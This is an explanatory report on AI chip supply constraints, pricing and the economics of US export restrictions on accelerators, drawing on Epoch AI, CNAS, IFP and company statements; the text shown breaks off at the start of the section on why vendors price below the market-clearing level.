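# AI Chip Supply, Demand and Pricing, and What It Costs Governments to Restrict Sales

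## What are AI accelerators, who sells them, and which sales do governments restrict?

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running artificial intelligence models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, an enormous number of times. Most of these multiplications don't depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel can do them far faster than an ordinary processor with a few powerful cores. The best-known accelerators, Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), were developed from chips that drew video games, a similarly parallel job. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same arithmetic but were not developed from graphics chips.

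According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's H100 accelerator launched in 2022 at about $34,000, and frontier AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that break down their costs. Most of these companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. The United States, where the largest vendors have their headquarters, bans or limits sales to some would-be buyers, especially Chinese ones.

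### From design to data centre

Making an accelerator takes several companies. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip and sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), most of whose plants are in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all leading accelerators. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

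Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and supply it with data quickly enough to keep it busy. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of it. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, by value, in 2025. These four companies therefore compete for inputs as well as customers, and if one gave up packaging capacity, another would want it.

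Vendors increasingly sell accelerators already wired together, dozens to a rack. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Many AI developers own few chips and rent from the cloud companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leases TPUs from Google and also uses Amazon's Trainium chips.

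### Who sells them, and where they end up

Counting chips is a poor way to compare vendors, because one chip may do several times the work of another. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* gives Epoch AI's estimates for computing power shipped between April and June 2026.

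| Designer | Accelerators | Share of computing power shipped | Route to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | 62.5% | Sells to cloud companies and others |
| Google | TPU | 25.4% | Uses them itself, rents them out, and has begun to sell them |
| Amazon | Trainium | 4.6% | Uses them itself and rents them out |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | 4.1% | Sells to cloud companies and others |
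| Huawei | Ascend | 3.2% | Sells mainly in China |

These estimates are fairly loose. For most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the top is about twice the bottom. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because the company discloses the most, and the Amazon figures are the least reliable. Google's share has probably risen since June. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, double the computing power it shipped in the second. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 21% over roughly the same period.

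Nvidia looks more dominant by revenue than by computing power. It took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to July. Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's chips, took in $16.7 billion from AI chips in the three months to August. Nvidia leads Broadcom by more than five to one in revenue, but leads Google by about two and a half to one in computing power. This is partly because Nvidia's revenue figure includes networking equipment, and partly because Google pays Broadcom a supplier's price while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's price. AMD's whole data-centre business, including ordinary server processors, took in $8.5 billion in the three months to September.

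Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies also rent machines in other countries, which the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts at roughly a fifth of the computing power available to them in November 2026. Smuggling makes it harder to tell where chips are. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

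### Scarcity in plain words

Most of the argument about what restrictions cost depends on a few economic terms, all of which can be illustrated with an invented example. Suppose a vendor gets 100 accelerators a month from its foundry. Each costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and buyers want 150 a month at that price.

This market is *supply-constrained*: at the current price, buyers want more chips than the vendor can deliver. If the price rose and the foundry could still make only two or three extra chips a month, supply would also be *inelastic*, meaning that it hardly responds to price over the period in question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) called the real supply chain "highly inelastic". Inelastic supply can still grow very fast. The computing power that vendors add each quarter has been doubling about every nine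 months, but it comes from factories that companies decided to build years earlier, and a higher price today would not get next year's factory built much sooner.

If the vendor raises its price far enough, say to $40,000, buyers will want exactly 100 chips. That is the *market-clearing price*, where the quantity buyers want equals the quantity available. A vendor may well choose to charge less.

*Scarcity rent* is the gap between what a scarce chip is worth to its buyer and what it costs to make. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and a buyer is willing to pay $40,000, the gap is $30,000. At a price of $30,000, the vendor collects $20,000 of the gap and the buyer keeps $10,000. If the memory maker then raises its prices, it takes some of the vendor's part. Something like the buyer's part appears in the rental market. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)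 reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. The increase goes to the cloud company that bought those chips years ago at the price of the time.

The last term is *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If a vendor has 50 unmet orders at $30,000 each, selling a chip to a buyer in Shanghai means not selling it to a buyer in Texas, so the opportunity cost of the Shanghai sale is the $30,000 the Texas buyer would have paid. If there is no queue and the foundry has idle capacity, the same sale costs the vendor only the $10,000 it takes to make another chip. The cost of a restriction depends almost entirely on which of these two situations holds.

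### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission for a shipment that would otherwise be illegal. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of these licences. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it keep a list of controlled goods, require licences for them and prohibit unauthorised exports.

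A vendor with an order from abroad first checks whether the chip is on the list. It then checks the destination, the customer, and the country where the customer's parent company is headquartered, since a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country can need a licence too. If the sale needs a licence, the vendor applies for one, and BIS reviews the application with other agencies.

BIS reviews each application under a policy it has set in advance. Under a *presumption of denial*, it refuses the license unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise, while under *case-by-case review* it starts without that presumption. Vendors can't count on a predictable answer under either policy, but the choice of policy affects how many companies apply. BIS forecast 100 more applications a year as a result of moving Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in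 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The United States can restrict the sale of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Malaysia because its foreign direct product rule extends US licence requirements to goods that factories abroad make with American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), noted that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it rewrote other parts of its regulations in November. The United States and several allies also control chipmaking machines, as well as high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

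To decide which accelerators are powerful enough to need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers peaks at about 990 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, which gives 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs about half as fast, but the bit length is twice as large, so the result is the same. A vendor therefore gains nothing by choosing which precision to quote, and where the results differ, BIS uses the highest.

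The original threshold was a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's score. At first the control applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had slower connections, until BIS banned them too. Later versions of the rule added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by chip area. This covers smaller chips that individually score below 4,800 but that a buyer could combine.

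Where governments set the export limit greatly affects how powerful a chip a restricted buyer can get. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that when the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, was among the best chips it could export, the top accelerator on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable one. Permission to sell the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. Both ratios compare theoretical peak arithmetic speed and leave out memory, which often determines how fast a model runs.

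BIS can apply the same measure to a whole data centre by adding up the values for its chips. Its latest rule sets a limit of 12 million, which the National Law Review (2026) calculates is about 758 H100s.

### The American rules since 2022

BIS and the White House have changed course several times:

- **October 2022:** BIS introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips as a class, requiring a licence to send them to China.
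- **October 2023:** In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS tightened the thresholds and so ended sales of the A800 and H800.
- **January 2025:** In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world, which the Trump administration declined to enforce that May.
- **April 2025:** The government extended the licence requirement to the H20.
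- **December 2025 and January 2026:** The government agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, and BIS then opened case-by-case review for China.
- **November 2026:** With *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS turned to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and added licence requirements for five more countries.

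The AI Diffusion Rule would have been by far the widest of these. It sorted countries into tiers and controlled some AI models' weights (the numbers that training produces) as well as chips. One provision let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. Most of the rule's requirements were to start on 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies and allied governments protested, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, which was not formally repealed until November 2026. Because the rule was never enforced, there are no sales figures to show what near-worldwide licensing would have cost a vendor, and the evidence has to come from the narrower restrictions on China.

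For counting costs, these rules divide the world's buyers into an *open market*, which vendors may sell to freely, and a *restricted market*, to which a government bars or limits sales. Nvidia's restricted market has become small. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data-centre products to China, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. It forecast about $130 billion in total revenue for the following quarter, with none from data-centre computing chips in China.

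Nvidia's revenue might have been even higher without the restrictions, so record revenue does not prove that they cost it nothing. But when demand exceeds supply, a vendor barred from selling to one customer may be able to sell the same chips to another, so the cost of a closed market depends partly on whether Nvidia can still sell every chip it makes.

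## Why is every advanced accelerator already sold?

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier. Two weeks later its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that demand still exceeded supply, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. The shortage has persisted despite this growth partly because of what buyers expect to earn from accelerators, and partly because suppliers expand cautiously.

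### What an accelerator is worth to a buyer

A buyer wants an accelerator for the computing it will do over its working life, and the rental market puts a price on that computing. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that the median on-demand rent for an Nvidia H200 was about $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025, up from about $3.20 a year before. One can estimate from that rent what a cloud company would pay for the chip.

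Only the rent in this example is a real figure. Suppose the company rents the chip out 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. Each year it spends $1,000 on electricity (about 1.4 kilowatts around the clock at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour) and $5,000 on the chip's share of the server, network, building and staff. It expects rents to fall by a fifth every year as better chips arrive, and plans to scrap the chip after four years. It also wants a 10% annual return, so it divides each year's money by 1.1 for every year it has to wait.

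| Year | Rent per hour | Rental income | Left after costs | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $24,500 | $18,500 | $16,800 |
| 2 | $3.20 | $19,600 | $13,600 | $11,300 |
| 3 | $2.56 | $15,700 | $9,700 | $7,300 |
| 4 | $2.05 | $12,600 | $6,600 | $4,500 |

The last column adds up to about $39,900, the most this company would pay for an H200. IFP found H200s on sale online for roughly $30,000 to $34,000, so the company would want to buy as many as it could keep 70% busy.

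The chip's value depends heavily on some of the assumptions. If the company can rent the chip out only half the time, the chip is worth about $23,000 and the company shouldn't buy it. If the company expects rents to stay at $4.00, the chip is worth nearly $59,000. Doubling the price of electricity lowers the value by only about $3,000. How much a buyer will pay therefore depends mostly on whether it thinks computing will still be scarce in two or three years.

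Recent rents have encouraged buyers to think so. A given chip normally rents for less as it ages. But the H100 was renting for more in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report also cites a rental index for the newer B200, which rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to more than $5.04 in mid-March.

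An AI developer that runs its own models may value a chip at more than it costs to rent. If the developer is turning customers away for lack of computing power, one more chip is worth the revenue from the extra customers that chip could serve. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours, which suggests that it was in roughly this position.

### What pushes demand up

Demand comes from training models and from inference, or running them for users. IFP reports that the computing needed to train a leading model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that inference was expected to account for up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. Much of the growth in inference comes from agents, models that carry out a task step by step on their own. Each step requires running the model again, so one request to an agent can take far more computing than one question to a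 chatbot.

More efficient models need fewer chips for any particular task, but CNAS found that growth in use has more than offset the savings. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. Google has said that it needs to double its computing capacity every six months.

Some of the demand comes from older services, such as recommendation systems, rather than from chatbots or agents. Kress told investors on 1 December that cloud companies were still moving these services onto accelerators, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡*. Governments have also become buyers. Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI", meaning computing systems that countries build for themselves, more than tripled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*.

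Developers also buy chips because they fear falling behind. A developer that runs short of computing power has to ration its customers, charge them more, cut research or train smaller models, and CNAS points out that each of these weakens it against its competitors. A chip's value to one developer therefore depends partly on how many chips the others have. When one developer doubles its order, the rest have a reason to order more, even if their own customers haven't changed. This demand probably doesn't respond much to price, but it could shrink quickly if the leading companies all slowed down together.

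In the spring, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle were planning almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI, according to CNAS. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October, 71% more than a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Nvidia's other data-centre customers, including smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Kress estimates that the major AI labs account for only about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026.

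Kress also said the cloud industry's backlog had reached about $2.5 trillion, up from about $2 trillion some three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). The backlog is the value of signed contracts for services that customers haven't yet received, and it is more than three times the five companies' planned spending for 2026. But the contracts run for years and cover electricity, buildings and software as well as chips, so the backlog is better evidence that demand will last than of how many accelerators anyone will order next year.

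### The scarcest input sets output

Every accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and a processor cut from a silicon wafer. Suppose a vendor can get enough wafers for 120,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 110,000 and enough memory for 100,000. It can ship only 100,000. If the foundry supplies another 20,000 processors, they will go unused. If the memory makers supply enough for another 30,000 accelerators, output will rise by only 10,000, because packaging will then run out.

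Supply is highly inelastic because total output rises only when someone expands whichever input is scarcest, and wafers, memory and packaging have all been short in 2026. If a vendor outbids another company for memory, the other company produces less.

**Leading-edge wafers.** The newest accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon mostly use TSMC's 3-nanometre (3nm) manufacturing process, a generation name that no longer measures anything on the chip. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have run at or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. IFP expected capacity to reach 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

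AI companies have been able to grow by outbidding phone makers for these wafers, but that can't go on much longer. IFP cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips would take about 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave little to win from other buyers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that both 3nm capacity and the newer 2nm capacity were still short.

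A new wafer plant takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new generation of manufacturing takes five to seven years from development to volume production. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting machines from its older 5nm lines to 3nm work. It also expects to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027 and has nearly 20 plants under way, according to AlphaSense's summary of the October call, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). It used to build four or five plants at a time, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

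**High-bandwidth memory.** Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from DRAM, in the same plants that make the ordinary DRAM used as working memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM takes a disproportionate amount of memory away from other products. CNAS found that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Newer accelerators also carry more HBM each, so the industry has to increase HBM output just to ship the same number of chips.

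All three big makers had sold their HBM capacity through 2026 by the time IFP wrote in March. Micron told investors in December that it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. Samsung planned to expand its HBM capacity by nearly 50%, to about 250,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2026. But Samsung has only about a fifth of the HBM market, so the expansion adds only about 10% to the world's supply, and most of it is for the newest type of HBM. SK Hynix and Micron are building plants that won't reach volume production before 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

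**Advanced packaging.** Industry estimates put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Packaging lines take less time to set up than wafer plants, but their equipment is also arriving late. Tom's Hardware reported in October that delivery times had grown to as long as eight months, up from three to six. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) had already put them at seven to nine months or more.

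CNAS reports that industry analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough CoWoS packaging. Some vendors are turning to other packaging suppliers. Amazon plans to package some of its Trainium 3 chips with an Intel technology in the first half of 2027, and Google will follow with a future TPU in 2028, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

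Substrates and testing capacity can also run short. Every accelerator sits on a substrate, a layer that connects it to the circuit board, and only a handful of companies make substrates that are good enough. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* calls the substrate one of the most critical bottlenecks, because newer accelerators need bigger and thicker ones. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and a chip from the next generation, Rubin, may take seven times as long.

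It is hard to say which input is scarcest now, partly because the answer keeps changing. Packaging was the main limit in 2023. In May 2026 CNAS thought wafers and memory had overtaken it, and quoted SemiAnalysis's description of CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing". Two months later Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that he would welcome competitors taking some of the work. His company sells packaging, so he had little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

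Packaging may also be the first shortage to ease. The research firm DIGITIMES expects demand to average about 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, according to udn. TSMC could meet all of that demand if its capacity reaches 227,000 wafers a month early enough in the year, although DIGITIMES expects the lines to be full. Memory will probably stay scarce for longer.

### Why suppliers don't build faster

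Accelerators are sold out in 2026 largely because TSMC and the major memory makers did not start enough new plants in 2023 and 2024. CNAS found that they spent less on new capacity in each of those years than in 2022, even though ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and orders for AI chips took off soon afterwards. TSMC expects to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. That is less than a tenth of what the five big cloud companies planned to spend that year, although TSMC makes nearly all of their accelerators.

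Chipmakers are cautious about expanding because they overbuilt in response to the Covid-19 chip shortage. Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. When car sales recovered, chipmakers had given the capacity to other customers, and otherwise finished cars sat in factory lots because they lacked parts worth a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Chip buyers then started ordering the same parts from several suppliers to be sure of getting enough. Chipmakers treated these duplicate orders as real demand, expanded, and ended up with idle plants and heavy losses.

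Memory shortages have repeatedly led to gluts, because high prices prompt every company to build and the new plants open together a few years later. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and bankruptcies and mergers have reduced that number to three. The remaining companies have reason to be cautious about adding capacity.

TSMC will also tend to build less than its customers would like, because it pays for the empty plant if it builds too much, while its customers lose most of the revenue if it builds too little. In January Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. In July he said that every customer sincerely tells him how many chips it needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own, lower estimate, and checks the progress of its customers' data centres so that its chips won't end up in storage.

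Early in 2026 Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity, and TSMC refused. It has also kept some capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when others would pay more.

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from its earlier range of $52–56 billion and announced another $100 billion for its Arizona site. In October it left the budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported, but said spending would keep rising with demand. Goldman Sachs expects it to spend $85 billion in 2027. Little of this money will produce accelerators before 2028.

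### Prepayments and reservations

A vendor can get a nervous supplier to build a new plant by taking on some of the risk. It might pay in advance for part of the plant's output, or promise to buy a fixed amount even if its needs change. In return, the vendor gets first claim on what the plant makes.

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the last increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, which fits the view that the memory shortage will outlast the others. It expects to pay $203 billion of the total in the financial year ending in January 2028 and $92 billion the year after.

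NVIDIA gives smaller suppliers cash. In October it announced that it would advance $1.1 billion to KYEC, which tests nearly all of NVIDIA's chips, for new facilities in the United States. It has also promised the packaging company Amkor nearly $3 billion, some of it in prepayments, and is putting several billion dollars into new lines at SPIL, another packaging company, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026).

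| Input | New capacity | Expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | TSMC's second plant in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 | AlphaSense |
| Wafers | TSMC's new 3nm plant in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2028 | AlphaSense |
| Wafers | TSMC's second plant in Japan | 2028 | AlphaSense |
| HBM | New plants of SK Hynix and Micron | 2027 at the earliest | IFP |
| Packaging | Amkor's expansion in South Korea | End of 2028 | NVIDIA |
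| Packaging | SPIL's lines for Nvidia in Taiwan | Mid-2029 | Trend |
| Substrates | Ibiden's expansion in Japan | From early 2028 | NVIDIA |
| Testing | KYEC's facilities in the United States | April 2027 | NVIDIA |

These contracts increase supply in the long run, but in the meantime they leave less for everyone else. IFP reports that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output. A smaller vendor that discovers mid-year that it needs more packaging may find none for sale at any price.

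These commitments also shift the risk of a glut from suppliers to Nvidia. According to Fortune's (2025) review of the risks Nvidia lists for investors, the company orders many parts more than a year ahead, often under prepaid contracts it can't cancel, and may be left with unsold stock and penalties if customers cut back. The commitments were far smaller then, but they now total $390 billion, more than nine months of revenue at the current rate. Nvidia therefore has a strong incentive to sell every chip it has ordered parts for.

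### What "sold out" means

The phrase became popular in November 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the company's results announcement that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (NVIDIA, 2025). Taken literally, this means that customers were already using the GPUs cloud companies had for rent. It doesn't imply that Nvidia had no chips left to sell.

Nvidia had plenty of unsold H200s, which are older than its Blackwell chips but still advanced by any ordinary standard. IFP reports that it was holding about 700,000 of them in late 2025, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. By March 2026 Nvidia had made another 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers. If it had sold none in the meantime, its stock was around 950,000.

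This is puzzling at first, because rents for H200s were rising at the same time and Nvidia said that installed ones were fully in use. By the arithmetic above, an H200 was worth more than its price, but that assumed the buyer had somewhere to put it. A cloud company with a limited number of powered racks will want to fill each one with the best chip it can get. If it expects Blackwells in a few months, an H200 bought today takes up a place that a better chip could have used. A company that already has H200s in its racks can keep renting them out.

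The newest generation of accelerators is more or less sold out, but the H200 clearly was not in early 2026. Selling a chip from unwanted stock has little opportunity cost, whereas making a new one may use up inputs that a newer chip needs.

A chip that Nvidia has sold may also not be in use yet. Nvidia earns the same revenue whether a cloud company installs its chips in a running data centre or stores them until one is ready, so evidence of use has to come from elsewhere. That evidence is fairly good. Google has said that even its eight-year-old TPUs are fully in use. Nvidia says its largest customers got their first systems with the new Vera Rubin chips running in about a month, twice as fast as with the previous generation. Both companies benefit from the belief that their chips are in heavy use. Rising rental prices are stronger evidence, because a customer who rents by the hour has little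 reason to pay for a chip it isn't using.

### Chips or electricity?

Accelerators are useless without a building that has enough electricity and cooling, so a company that can't get one may not want more chips even if it badly needs computing power. CNAS found that electricity for data centres was the most common limit on AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025, and that chips became the most common limit in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and that it was chips again. His colleague said in March that it was memory.

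The change didn't reach everyone at once. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main worry. A company's tightest limit depends on contracts it signed years ago, so one that bought plenty of electricity but too few chips will describe the market differently from one that did the opposite. The two shortages also affect each other. A company that expects to be short of electricity orders fewer chips, so chipmakers build fewer, and when the electricity arrives there aren't enough chips to use it.

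For the next year, chips look like the tighter limit. Nvidia's Kress said on 1 December that customers have largely arranged electricity for the data centres they plan for 2027, and for some of those planned for early 2028. After that, the supply of powered data centres depends on how many projects local governments approve, and several US states have received a very large number of applications. TSMC reached a similar view in October after reviewing US construction and power supply. Both companies have a stake in the forecast, but both have also invested a lot of their own money based on it.

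American companies build many of their data centres abroad, often in allied countries. CNAS concludes that if the United States stopped chips from going there, electricity could become the limit again, and American companies might have chips they couldn't power. Restricting sales to China doesn't have that effect, because American companies weren't planning to expand there.

### Is some of the demand an illusion?

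CNAS describes chip allocation in 2026 as zero-sum, meaning that each chip sent to China is one fewer for buyers in the United States and allied countries. That holds only if those buyers would actually buy the chips, and two practices could make their demand look larger than it is.

In circular financing, a vendor lends its money or credit to customers who then buy its chips. The biggest case is a data-centre campus in Ohio that will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively and that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Nvidia has guaranteed payments there that could reach $105 billion, and its total guarantees could reach $118 billion, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Nvidia also has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds, the newer and smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Under these agreements, it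 earns revenue from selling the hardware, plus a share of rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

Such deals raise demand by letting customers buy more than they could finance on their own. The extra demand is sound if people pay OpenAI enough for its models to cover the loan, in which case the guarantee will only have made the loan cheaper. Otherwise, Nvidia will end up paying for chips it sold. The same uncertainty applies to any part of the $2.5 trillion backlog that young companies have promised to pay for out of revenue they don't have yet.

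But circular financing can't explain much of the shortage in 2026. The first of the Ohio guarantees won't take effect until Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and Nvidia says it has paid nothing on any guarantee so far. More than half of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, which can borrow without its help. Neoclouds are weaker customers, but they account for much less of Nvidia's business than hyperscalers do. Kress said in December that neoclouds' financing costs had risen and that they were recalculating how much they could afford to build.

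The other practice is double ordering, which did much damage after the pandemic. A company that expects to get only half of what it asks for may ask for twice as much. An AI developer may also discuss the same project with three cloud companies, each of which then orders chips for it. The duplicate orders stay hidden during a shortage because nobody cancels until chips are easy to get. Wei's remark about adding up the truth suggests that he sees a good deal of double ordering.

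The larger the shortage, the more double ordering it would take to explain all of it. In November 2025 Wei said that demand for TSMC's most advanced capacity was about three times what it could supply. If so, two in every three orders would have to be duplicates to account for the whole shortage, which is hard to believe. But a Taiwanese brokerage's June forecast, reported in udn's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, put the gap between TSMC's demand and supply at only 15% to 20% in 2027. If that means orders exceed supply by that much, the gap would close if between one in eight and one in six orders were duplicates. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the brokerage's is for a later year and probably covers more of TSMC's business, and the brokerage may already have discounted some orders. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but says he isn't sure whether there will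 be a dip before then.

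## How do vendors price chips they cannot make enough of?

Nvidia charges far more for an accelerator than it pays to make one, but apparently less than many customers would pay, since at the current price they want more chips than it can deliver. A vendor that cared only about this year's profit would raise the price until demand fell to match supply.

### What the textbook predicts

The imaginary vendor from earlier gets 100 accelerators a month and sells them for $30,000 each, though buyers want 150 at that price. If it charges $31,000, a few buyers drop out, but it still sells every chip and earns an extra $100,000 a month. It can keep raising the price up to the market-clearing price of $40,000, where it earns $1 million a month more than at $30,000. If it charged more than that, it would have chips left over.

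This is the standard prediction for a seller with fixed capacity, and it also implies that the chips go to whoever values them most. At $30,000, the vendor has to choose between customers by something other than price, and it may serve one who would have paid at most $32,000 before one who would have paid $50,000.

A queue at the listed price means that the vendor is charging less than the market-clearing price. Nvidia has such a queue. In August 2026 it forecast 70% revenue growth for its 2028 financial year, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "our demand is much greater than 70%" and that supply was the limit, according to Primary Ignition's *Nvidia Fiscal 2028 Revenue Forecast Stuns Wall Street With 70% Growth Pledge* (2026). Duplicate orders can exaggerate a queue, so offers to pay more are better evidence. IFP reports that some of TSMC's customers have offered double the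 regular price for wafers, which they would have no reason to do if TSMC were charging the market-clearing price.

### Why charge less?

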